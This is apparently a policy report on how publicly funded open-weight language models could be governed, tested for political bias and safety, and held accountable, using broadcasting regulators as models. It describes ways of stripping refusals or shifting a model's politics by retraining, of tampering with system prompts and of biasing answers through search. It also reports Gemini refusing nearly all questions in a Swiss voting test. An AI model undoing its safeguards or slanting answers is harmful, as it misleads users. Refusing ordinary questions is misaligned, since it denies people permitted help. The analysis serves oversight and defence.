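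Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the standard. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated it, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter rules are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely. Solomon Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, compared nine recent models and found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. This is consistent with strong political control, but his comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the training data or the company's own choices.

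The Chinese pass rate combines political offences with privacy violations, discrimination and obscenity. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a translation of a draft standard for training data, likewise notes that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. If a public body in a democracy published only one safety score, readers couldn't tell how much of it was political either. The body should publish a result for each category, along with the test questions.

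### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States has used its purchasing power to influence models' political content. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (23 July 2025) allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and remain ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

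The order's complaint had a real basis. Google's Gemini had drawn historical figures with the wrong race or sex, and Google suspended its generation of images of people. A government may also reasonably refuse to buy software that gets history wrong. But the only dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, so a developer who wants federal contracts has a strong reason to look for left-wing bias and much less reason to look for right-wing bias.

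The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must ask sellers for a usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers, and may also ask about training, hidden instructions and bias tests. An agency can end the contract of a seller that refuses to correct a violation, and the executive order makes the seller pay for removing the model. Models under a free open-source licence don't need these contract terms, though agencies are supposed to check the models before use. An agency that downloaded OLMo would therefore have to do the checking itself.

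Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate their own models. By contrast, a contract clause proposed in June 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, would let the government test them. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the government could test a model without warning, using secret questions that it would have to reveal only when it penalised a contractor for bias. The clause would also require contractors to "ensure" neutrality, whereas an earlier draft asked only for commercial efforts.

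Nobody can train a model to pass secret test questions. But a company that can't see the questions must guess what officials consider neutral, and the safest guess is whatever the president is known to think. A public AI body could avoid this by having an outside tester keep the questions secret during each round of testing and publish them afterwards.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US defence department reportedly gave Anthropic an ultimatum to let the government use its model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

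Anthropic did not give way, and the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The president and the department also designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying. GSA removed Anthropic from its contract programmes, as Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) recounts. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March, after it had lost the contracts.

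The department had a serious argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide which lawful operations an army carries out, and that a buyer who dislikes a product's conditions can go elsewhere. But the government went further and made agencies that used Claude for ordinary office work stop using it too, so the penalty also affected work unrelated to weapons or surveillance.

GSA then proposed a similar condition for other companies. Its draft clause of March 2026 gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's policies. GSA dropped both provisions from the June version after industry objected.

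State advertising can put this kind of pressure on broadcasters. Under Orbán, the Hungarian government spent most of its advertising money on friendly outlets, and other outlets had to operate without that money. The dispute with Anthropic became public because the company refused. A smaller supplier that depended on one ministry might have agreed quietly, and the only trace would have been a new condition in a contract.

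If the model had been open-weight, the Pentagon would hardly have needed an ultimatum, because it could have retrained its own copy to remove the refusals. The builder could have relied only on the licence, so a public model's principles can't stop a determined ministry.

### Instructions that are not in the weights

The operator of a chatbot usually adds a system prompt, text that the model receives before each conversation and that users normally don't see. A few sentences in this prompt can change the model's answers within minutes, without retraining. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing its prompts.

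When a model's weights are open, researchers can put several hundred questions to the public chatbot and to a downloaded copy of the model behind it, run with the operator's published prompt. If the chatbot's answers are consistently more favorable to the government than the copy's, something besides the published model and prompt is probably influencing them. Researchers can't make this comparison with a closed model because they can't download a copy.

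A chatbot's search tool could bias its answers. Li and colleagues gave models articles from different countries' state media and asked them about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media the model had been given, most strongly when the articles came from English-language outlets aimed at foreigners. The operator of a public chatbot should therefore publish the list of sites it searches as well as its prompt.

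### What the published files can show

Anyone with the training data can search it for text from their own government's press releases, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese ones. Omissions are harder to find. An auditor would have to count the pages from each national newspaper in the training data and compare the counts with those in a public copy of the web. Suppose the web copy held 200,000 pages from each of two newspapers, but the training data included 120,000 from one and 3,000 from the other. The second newspaper might have opted out, which an archived copy of its robots.txt file would show. If it hadn't, the builders would need to explain the difference.

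The builders could also publish a false record. Retraining the whole model to check it would cost tens of millions of francs, but Apertus comes with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An auditor could start from one checkpoint, train on the data listed for the next stretch and see whether the result came close to the next checkpoint. The match wouldn't be exact, because processors round numbers slightly differently. A stretch covering a thousandth of the main Apertus run would take about 6,000 processor-hours, or 18,000 francs at 3 francs an hour. If the auditor chose the stretch at random, the builders wouldn't know in advance which part of the record would be checked.

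Checkpoints also help to locate the stage at which a lean appeared. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, developed a way to compare a base model with the assistant made from it. They gave the model a Swiss politician's answers to 60 policy questions and had it predict that person's answer to one more. They repeated this with up to 192 members of parliament and calculated

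bias = average predicted probability of "yes" − share of politicians who said "yes".

One of the seven questions was whether it is best for a child when a parent stays home full-time. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights overestimated agreement by 21 percentage points, and the assistant version underestimated it by 26.5. Post-training had reversed the direction of the bias, but the average size of the bias over all seven questions rose only from 9.2 to 9.4 points, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the reversal.

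This method is more stable than asking a model for its opinion. In one of Haller and colleagues' examples, a small Llama model's answer changed from "no" to "yes" when they reworded a question without changing its meaning. But their method didn't work on the base version of OLMo they tested, which predicted "no" all 1,222 times. The method also treats parliament's opinions as the neutral point, which would suit the parties that won the last election.

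### Forty-eight Swiss votes

The choice of test can greatly change the result. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before elections. He then tested nine leading models on 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, using the country's four national languages. The models read official information about each proposal and had to answer yes or no. He left Google's Gemini out of the main results because it refused 98 per cent of the questions in the main version of the test.

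On the questionnaire, the models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party, as Barmettler had expected from earlier research. On the votes, most agreed more with two parties of the centre and centre-right, Die Mitte and the FDP. The average correlation between how far right a party was and how much the models agreed with it went from −0.77 on the questionnaire to +0.34 on the votes. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it would vote.

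Some of this centrism may come from memorised results. The questions included each vote's title and date, and many of the results were probably in the models' training data. GPT-5.4 matched the real outcome in 47 of the 48 votes. Centre parties are usually on the winning side in Switzerland, so a model that repeated those results would look centrist.

Memory can't explain why Grok voted yes only three times and Mistral's model eight times. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so their bias was against change in general. The Swiss AI Charter's preference for gradual steps could produce the same bias in Apertus, which was not among the nine models tested. The Apertus team could check by training a version without that clause and testing both versions on the same votes.

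The models' answers also varied by language. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98 per cent of the votes, but Mistral's model did so on only half. A public model as inconsistent as Mistral's could give Romansh and German speakers different answers about the same ballot.

A government could cite the questionnaire to accuse a model of left-wing bias, and the builder could cite the votes in response. A public body should therefore choose several tests before training finishes and publish all the results.

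It will also need many more than 48 questions. If a model's true rate of yes answers is 50 per cent, the margin of error with 48 independent questions is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 48) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points either way. That is enough to detect a model that nearly always votes no, but not a gentle push in the government's favour. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 55 per cent between two versions, testers would need roughly 1,600 questions for each. Even then, a slant that appeared only in answers about one scandal could escape them.

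### Why openness is not enough

All these checks take experts, time and money. Nobody reads 15 trillion tokens, and most users will never look at the data record. Experts usually start checking after release, and if they find a bias, they can publish it but can't make the builder correct it.

Open weights also make the model easier to distort. A government could download it, train it on a few thousand more articles, as Waight and colleagues did, and offer the result to schools under the original name. The builder can make this easier to spot by publishing a checksum for each release, a short code calculated from the file. If someone changes even one weight, the file's code will no longer match the published one.

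### A register of government requests

Tests can show that a model has become more favorable to the government, and a data record can show which texts the builders added or removed. But to learn whether a minister asked for these changes, outsiders would need a public register of government requests, which none of the works cited here proposes for a public model.

American purchasing rules go part of the way toward a register of changes made for governments. OMB allows agencies to ask sellers what they changed to comply with other governments' rules, and GSA's June proposal would make sellers report such changes within 30 days of winning a contract. But these reports go to American officials, not the public, and leave out anything the American government itself asked for. Since 2010, Google has published figures on governments' requests to remove content, so a register that includes the home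 government is practical.

Australia's disclosure rule for its public broadcaster covers formal orders from ministers. An AI register should also cover phone calls, suggestions, conditions in government contracts and requests that the builder refused. Each entry would list who asked, what they wanted, how the builder replied and which version of the model, if any, changed as a result. The register should also record when anyone responsible for the model charter or post-training leaves, and who replaces them, because outsiders can't learn this from the model's files.

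Suppose a ministry asked the builder to remove a website it considered a source of disinformation about a dam project, and the builder agreed. Researchers would know from the entry which two versions to compare and on what subject. They could then write several hundred questions about the dam instead of testing every political topic for a small shift. Most entries would probably be routine, such as a tax office pointing out a wrong deadline. The builder should still record them, because even a request to correct the unemployment figures could be an attempt to mislead the public.

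Officials can avoid the register by hinting at what they want in informal conversation. To make that riskier, the law could require the ministry and the builder to each log their contacts with the other and send the logs to an independent auditor, who would investigate any contact that appeared in only one. If neither side logged a contact, the auditor would have to rely on staff to report it, so the law should also protect employees who do.

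## What safety tests should come before release, and who answers for the model afterwards?

A public broadcaster often has to pass a test before opening a new channel or online service. The British and German tests protect commercial rivals and limit public spending; they don't assess danger. They are still a useful starting point for AI because their rules set out who starts a test, who gives evidence and who can refuse approval.

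### Permission to launch a channel

The BBC first decides whether a planned change to its services is "material", meaning that it may significantly harm fair competition. If it is, the BBC's board carries out a public interest test. Under Ofcom's *Guidance for assessing the impact of proposed changes* (2026), the board must find that the change serves the BBC's mission, that the BBC has taken reasonable steps to avoid unnecessary harm to competitors, and that the public value justifies any remaining harm. It must also consult competitors while their comments can still affect the plan.

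The BBC then publishes the proposal and sends it to Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, which has six weeks to respond. If Ofcom doesn't reply in that time, the BBC may proceed. Ofcom may let the change go ahead, send it back or investigate further. It may refuse a change only after completing a full investigation, which can take six months.

Ofcom does use these powers. When the BBC wanted to bring back BBC Three as a television channel, Ofcom insisted on a full assessment before approving it (law firm Wiggin, *Ofcom launches full competition assessment into BBC’s proposal to launch BBC Three*). In another case, the BBC decided that three new music streams were not material, but Ofcom disagreed and called for a test (Mann, 2024, *Ofcom calls for BBC Sounds public interest test*).

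The process has since become lighter. The UK Government's *Updates to BBC Framework Agreement* (2025) ended the rule that every new service automatically counts as material. Ofcom can also now approve a material change based on the BBC's own work. Critics worried that this would reduce independent scrutiny, and Ofcom acknowledges that the BBC has an incentive to approve its own plans.

Germany leaves the decision to the broadcaster's own council. Under the three-step test, before a broadcaster such as ZDF launches or substantially changes an online service, it must set out how far the service meets society's democratic, social and cultural needs, how much it adds to the quality of competition between media, and what it will cost.

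The treaty text published by BLM, Bavaria's regulator for private broadcasting, gives outsiders at least six weeks to comment. The council must hire an expert to assess the market effects and publish the expert's name. Approval requires two thirds of the members present and a majority of all members, so at ZDF at least 31 of its 60 members must agree. The council publishes its reasons, and a state authority checks that the decision was lawful.

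German broadcasters may also try a service for six months without the test, or for a year if they start the test in the meantime. They have to limit the number of users so that the trial doesn't become a launch. The BBC may run pilots too, but it can't assume they are exempt from testing. If it skips a required test, Ofcom can freeze the change.

For an AI body, Ofcom is the better example of who should decide whether to release a model, because it has no stake in the launch. Germany's requirement for an outside expert and its use of limited trials are also worth copying.

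### Nobody can recall a downloaded model

A broadcaster that makes a mistake can stop showing the programme and broadcast a correction. The builder of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't switch off the copies people already have.

Those copies may not keep their safeguards either, because anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the post-training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. A base model isn't trained to refuse them at all. Testing only whether the finished assistant refuses dangerous requests therefore reveals very little about what the model could do for someone determined to misuse it.

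The test also has to come before the first publication, which may be earlier than the official release. OpenEuroLLM says Prelude, its experimental base model, has 9.1 billion weights. In July 2026 the model was still training on the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy, but the team was already publishing checkpoints that anyone could download under the Apache 2.0 licence. The team warned that these were for research on training, not for real use, and that it had applied no safety training. Each upload came with a quick check, which the team calls a smoke test, in which the model completed four sentences, such as "The capital of France is", in 36 languages. The team was still working on a proper evaluation.

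Prelude is too small for publishing its checkpoints during training to matter much, and researchers learn a lot from unfinished models. But in March OpenEuroLLM (2026) said a larger model would follow. If the team also published that model's checkpoints during training, a test of the finished model would come months too late. Prelude's software saves a checkpoint every 2,400 steps, or nearly 500 over the whole run, so nobody could test them all. A founding charter could let builders publish checkpoints freely up to a fixed amount of computing, and require them to keep later ones private until the finished model has passed its safety tests.

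### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "general-purpose" models. The European Commission counts a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (additions or multiplications). The Act also covers models, such as Apertus, that builders outside the EU offer there.

Builders of these models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* lists technical documentation among the duties from which open-source builders are exempt. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the data summary.

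To qualify, a builder must use a free and open-source licence, publish the weights, architecture and instructions for use, and not make money from the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. GPT-NL probably won't qualify, because TNO will control who gets a licence.

These duties do not include safety tests. Among builders of general-purpose models, only those whose models carry "systemic risk" must look for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-source models in this class are not exempt. The law presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* sets out. The Commission can also add a smaller model with equivalent abilities or impact.

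The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the duties for general-purpose models, which are in Articles 51 to 55. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amends Article 50 and then Article 56, with no changes to the articles between them.

A rough formula shows where the public models stand:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, the software performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical model with 400 billion weights, the number Domyn plans for its competition entry, trained on as many tokens as Apertus was.

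| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude 9B | 9 billion | 10 trillion (planned) | 5.4 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| Hypothetical large model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 360% |

Apertus would have crossed the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens, and the large model would cross it at just over 4 trillion. But many large models use only some of their weights for each token. If this one used a tenth of them, its training compute would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the presumption would no longer apply. So a design choice made for efficiency could determine whether European law requires a safety test.

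The threshold may also change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted it updated because tens of models would soon pass the level set in 2023. The Commission had not committed to an update. If it raises the threshold to focus on the largest companies, public models will fall even further below it.

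The Act doesn't require a safety evaluation for either Apertus or Prelude unless the Commission singles them out. Otherwise, the duty would have to come from a public body's founding charter or the funder's grant agreement.

Even for models above the threshold, the Act suits companies better than public bodies. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. Fifteen million euros is more than the whole subsidy for GPT-NL. Taxpayers would in effect pay the fine, and the builder would have less money to fix the problem. The Commission can also order a recall, but that won't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

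A builder also has no official standard it could meet to prove it had tested enough. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, notes that the Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models. A builder can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, but doing so doesn't create a legal presumption that it has complied with the Act.

### What the Apertus team tested

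The Apertus team tested its model for safety, although the Act did not require it to. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran existing safety benchmarks and wrote their own, the Constitutional Harms Test. It covers nine kinds of failure, including support for discrimination, exploitation of people, poor responses to someone at risk of self-harm, dangerous misinformation and the undermining of humanitarian work. They also tested the model by hand, treating malicious users separately from misguided ones.

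They published faults they found in the testing tools as well as in the model. For example, one tool had wrongly classed a response as toxic. This helps other public builders, who might otherwise spend a month fixing a problem that exists only in the benchmark. Testing is also harder for a model with so many languages, since a tool that works in English may misjudge an answer in Romansh.

The Apertus team filtered toxic text and personal information out of the pretraining data. It still warns that the model may invent facts or produce toxic text, and that nobody should deploy it without "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing". The team is honest about these risks, but it leaves much of the testing to users. The canton of Ticino can reasonably test its own translations, but neither it nor a school can reasonably find out whether the model would help someone attack a power grid.

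The nine kinds of failure concern the model as the team released it. An open-weight model also raises the question of what it could do if someone retrained it to cause harm.

### Testing for the worst case

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI ran before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. The company's own researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, then compared the result with other models. The modified model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its threshold for high risk. It was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than the open models that people could already download, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

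Newer models have overtaken all of these, but the method still makes sense because it gives a rough upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the weights. That estimate will become outdated as people find better ways to adapt the model and connect it to better tools after the test. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome, much as the BBC has an interest in passing its own proposals.

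A builder can reduce the danger before training by removing hazardous texts from the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtering remained effective through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, far more than safeguards added in post-training could withstand. It did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

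The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the conversation, so filtering protects least when the model has a search tool. Filtering also works best on knowledge that comes from identifiable texts. It is less suited to hacking, because that skill grows out of ordinary programming, which no builder would want to remove.

The builder of a fully open model promises to publish its training data, but anyone could compare that data with a full copy of the web to find what the filter removed. Much of the removed text would be harmless, because filters make mistakes, but the comparison would still help someone looking for the harmful text. It would be safer to publish the subjects the filter covers and the share of text it removed, and to give the full list of removed text only to an outside evaluator. The evaluator could also check that nobody had used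 the biology filter to remove unrelated text, such as articles from a hostile newspaper.

A builder has to decide how to filter the training data before it spends millions on pretraining. A release test that begins when the model is finished would come too late to shape what may be the most effective safeguard available.

### How much danger does a small public model add?

There is a good case for releasing small public models without long safety tests. Someone who wants help with a crime will choose the most capable model available, and that will not be Apertus. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on 3 December the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The lag in hacking was longer, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months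 behind on cyber* (2026). The Artificialy engineer estimated that the first Apertus was about two years behind at launch. Blocking its release would therefore have protected almost nobody, and a long test would have used money and time that the team needed for its languages.

For weapons and hacking, this argument seems right about Apertus and Prelude as they are now. It is much weaker as a permanent exemption.

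If a release test only compares each new model with those already available, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a rule allows any model that is no more than 5 per cent better at a dangerous task than the best model people can already download. After ten releases, each using the full allowance, the best available model would be 63 per cent better than the original one (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though no single builder had added much. A release test therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with what is already available.

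Size is also an unreliable guide to capability. A small model trained on good data, or on the answers of a much larger one, may be more capable than its number of operations suggests. And public models won't necessarily stay small, since one with more than 400 billion weights is planned.

A public model can also do harm without being the most capable model available. It may write convincing scam messages in a language that commercial models handle badly. Schools and public offices may trust it because the state paid for it. If it gives a distressed teenager bad advice, the advice is no less harmful because a stronger model was available elsewhere.

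It would be sensible to give every public model a cheap test for ordinary harms and a quick screening for dangerous abilities. Only models that exceed a computing limit or do unexpectedly well in the screening would need the expensive worst-case test.

### A release test for a public model

The table combines the broadcasters' procedures with the kind of testing OpenAI did on gpt-oss. Nobody has tried this combination on a public model, and the limits in the table are only suggestions.

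| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | The builder publishes its plans for computing, data filters and tests; outsiders have six weeks to comment | The body's council |
| After pretraining | An outside evaluator screens the base model, and runs worst-case tests if training took more than 10²⁴ operations or the screening raises concerns | The evaluator |
| Hosted trial | A limited number of people use the model as a hosted service for up to six months | The builder, after the evaluator's screening |
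| Publication of the weights | The evaluator reports, and a decision with reasons follows | An independent release panel |

Prelude would need only the screening, while Apertus 70B would get the full test. The hosted trial is the German idea of a trial with a limited number of users, and it suits AI well because the builder can end it at any time. The drawback is that researchers who want the weights, and students whose theses depend on them, would have to wait a few more months.

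**Capability thresholds.** The council should approve the limits before training, when nobody is yet attached to the model. For biology, the evaluator might remove the model's safeguards and give it to people without specialist training. The model would exceed the limit if it made them much more successful at a difficult but harmless laboratory task than they are with existing tools. A limit for hacking might be based on attacks against practice networks that the evaluator has built.

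Such trials need a lot of people. If 20 per cent of volunteers succeed without the model, the evaluator would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 30 per cent. With 60 in each group, it could reliably detect only a rise to about 43 per cent or more. So a small trial that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the model is safe. The rule should require the evaluator to show that any increase is probably below the limit, so that the builder can't pass by paying for a trial too small to detect an increase.

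Even the small version is expensive for a body with an evaluation budget of a few million francs a year. Public builders could share the cost by using the same tasks and the same comparison group of volunteers, who do the tasks without the model.

The council should choose the evaluator for at least three releases, because a builder that chose a new one for every model would soon stop hiring strict ones. The builder should also have no say in whether the contract continues. A protected evaluation budget would pay for the work. The evaluator would need the base model, the list of filtered texts and the right to interview staff. It should be free to publish its conclusions, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and it should not sell advice to the builder while evaluating its models.

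Few organisations have the skills to test a model's safety. Many of those that do depend on large AI companies for access or income, which creates a conflict of interest when they test a public competitor to those companies. Government institutes could run the tests instead, but Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is part of the science ministry. If it tested a British public model, ministers would control both the model's funding and the safety report. A public body could ask another country's institute to test the model, or have two evaluators work separately and publish any disagreement.

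The evaluator that can stop a release should test only for the dangers on the approved list. Political-bias tests should also be public, but their results should not be grounds for refusing a release. Otherwise a government could block a model by calling its answer about a scandal a safety problem.

The council could appoint a panel of perhaps five people, for fixed terms, to decide whether to release the model's weights. They would need knowledge of security, biology and public law, and neither the builder's staff nor ministry officials could serve. The panel could approve the weights, approve them with conditions, delay release and ask for more tests, or keep the model as a hosted service. It would publish its reasons in each case.

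If Ofcom doesn't reply within six weeks, the BBC may go ahead, which is acceptable because it can close a bad music station later. Nobody can take back released weights, so the default here should be reversed, and a model should not be released just because the panel hasn't replied. But if a missing reply always blocked release, someone on the panel could delay a model until after an election by doing nothing. The panel should therefore have twelve weeks to decide. If it missed that deadline, the builder could ask a court to order it to decide, and people could go on using the hosted version. The panel could delay a model for three months at a time, and each time it would have to name the limit that the model might exceed.

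Someone also has to be responsible for each part of this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains four roles that the Code requires developers of systemic-risk models to assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing time.

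A smaller public body could adopt the same roles. The council would provide oversight, and the director would own the risk and answer for it. A safety team would support the director and monitor the model, and the outside evaluator would provide assurance. Assigning these roles would make it harder for anyone to disclaim responsibility after an accident.

### Complaints after release

Viewers who object to a BBC programme complain to the BBC first. If they are still unhappy, they can go to Ofcom, which judges the programme against its own code. This lets the BBC correct simple mistakes quickly, and the complainant can still get an outside opinion.

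Most complaints about the BBC never reach Ofcom, so Ofcom could miss a pattern in the ones the BBC handles badly. Since December 2025 Ofcom has had to review a representative sample of the complaints the BBC resolved itself and report on them every year. The UK Government also extended Ofcom's standards to the BBC's news website, apps and social media accounts, although people must normally complain within 30 working days of publication.

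A public AI body could use the same arrangement, with an outside regulator that samples its complaints. The deadline would need changing, because a news article appears once but a model can give the same harmful answer to a new user two years later. People should be able to complain about a version for as long as the builder supports it.

The regulator would also need a way to reproduce the problem, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Complainants could submit the question, the answer and the version of the model, and the regulator could run the question repeatedly on its own copy. If the model gives the bad answer 3 per cent of the time, 100 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once, since 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. The regulator couldn't do this with a closed model that the company had since replaced.

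An error rate of 1% may be tolerable for recipes but not for drug doses. So the regulator should report how often a failure occurs and how serious it is, as well as whether it upheld the complaint.

Regulators shouldn't have to rely on public complaints to learn of the most serious cases. The AI Act requires incident reports from builders of systemic-risk models and from providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, but not from the builder of a smaller general-purpose model like Apertus. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. A public builder's founding charter should require it to report serious incidents to its regulator, however small the model is.

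### Who is responsible for an altered model?

Many people will use a version of the model that someone else has changed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that, under the AI Act, a person who alters a model becomes its legal provider only if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission wants to avoid burdening everyone who makes a small adjustment.

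For Apertus 70B, the limit of one third of the original training compute is about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. Earlier experiments with Llama 2 showed that training on 64,000 scripted news articles could change how a model described China's political system. At 1,000 tokens an article, training Apertus on that many would use less than 1/70,000 of the limit. Someone could change the model's politics or remove its safeguards without becoming its provider.

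Oddly, the rule also lets people alter a fully open model much more before they take on any duties. When nobody knows how much computing the original took, the limit for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³ operations, according to Mondaq. The limit for Apertus, whose builders published their figures, is about 63 times higher.

The Act has other rules for people who build products with a model. Someone who uses Apertus to sort job applications, for instance, will have duties under the rules for high-risk systems, which the European Parliament expects to apply from December 2027. But those duties depend on how people use the product, and most may not apply to a general chatbot with its safeguards removed.

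A public body could divide responsibility more simply. It would answer for the weights it published, anyone who altered them would answer for the changes, and the operator of a chatbot would answer for the chatbot's instructions, search tool and filters. When someone complained about an altered version, the regulator could put the same question to the original. The public body would have to fix the problem if both versions gave the harmful answer about equally often, while the complaint would go to whoever altered the model if only the altered version did. A news agency and a newspaper that rewrites its reports divide responsibility in a similar way, but a newspaper is much easier to trace than someone who uploads a model anonymously.

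### Control of the name

A builder can still control the use of its model's name after releasing weights it can't take back. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people alter and sell the model, but gives them the right to use the builder's trademarks only to describe where the model came from. If a ministry retrained Apertus to praise the government and offered it to schools as "Apertus", a builder that had registered the name could go to court.

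The rule could allow only unaltered copies to use the name alone, and anyone could confirm that a copy is unaltered with the published checksum. Altered versions could say that they are "based on" the model. The body might also offer a separate mark to altered versions that pass its tests, which would help a school choose among a hundred derived models. It would have to grant the mark based only on test results, because otherwise it could punish a developer whose product it disliked.

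A trademark mainly protects people who trust the name, which is important for a public body. It won't stop criminals from misusing the model, since they have no reason to advertise where it came from.

### The hosted service

The operator of a hosted service can correct it for everyone who uses it. If Apertus gave a wrong emergency number on the Public AI Inference Utility, a free service that runs on donated computers, the operator could add an instruction or a filter within hours and replace the weights later. Ticino and Proton, which run their own copies, would have to update those themselves.

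The Swiss universities build the model, but a separate non-profit runs this service, so a founding charter for the builder wouldn't bind the operator. A contract could require the operator to install urgent corrections on every donated machine within a day, tell the builder about serious incidents and publish the instructions it gives the model. It should also cover what happens if a partner withdraws its computers, because a service that depends on donations may be hardest to keep running when a widely reported fault brings more people to check it.

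The operator needs to know some of what users ask in order to find faults, but people may tell a chatbot about their health or their debts. The operator could keep conversations only when a user reports a problem and agrees to share them, and delete them once the regulator has closed the case. It would miss some failures this way, but this is probably the right choice for a service that people are supposed to trust because it is public.

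An operator that can correct a model within hours could use the same power to make it more favourable to a minister. The operator should therefore publish each emergency change and the reason for it, and remove the change after 30 days unless the regulator agrees to keep it. If publishing the details of a change would reveal something dangerous, the operator could give them to the regulator and publish only the subject and the date.

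When a fault is serious, the builder should tell everyone it can reach, as a carmaker does with a defective brake. Apertus's builders have the email addresses of people who downloaded version 1.5, and GPT-NL's builders will know who holds a licence. Neither group can contact someone who got a copy from a friend. For those people, the builder can only publish a clear warning next to the old version, explain what is wrong with it and make the replacement easy to install.

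## How can several countries govern one model together?

When a public model has a dangerous fault, somebody has to warn its users and publish a replacement. If one country built the model, it is clear who is responsible. OpenEuroLLM has partners in nine countries, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM* page, and no single parliament could write its founding charter. Shared control should make it harder for one government to change a model to serve its own interests, because the others would have to agree. But it can also let one government delay the rest, or lead each to assume that another is dealing with a fault.

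ARTE, which is half French and half German, and ARD, which links Germany's regional stations, have each been under shared control for decades. The lessons for AI are inferences from these two broadcasters.

### ARTE: two halves and a joint centre

France and eleven German states signed a treaty in October 1990 to create a cultural television channel, now called ARTE, in Strasbourg. The treaty makes the channel alone responsible for its programmes, staff and budget. Only its members may supervise it, and no public authority, including the French broadcasting regulator, may intervene. Xavier de Villepin's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères* (1991), a French Senate report on the treaty, explains that a channel under one country's rules could not really belong to two, and that the Germans thought French broadcasting law too strict and too unstable. As a result, ARTE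 had more protection from French politicians than France's own channels did.

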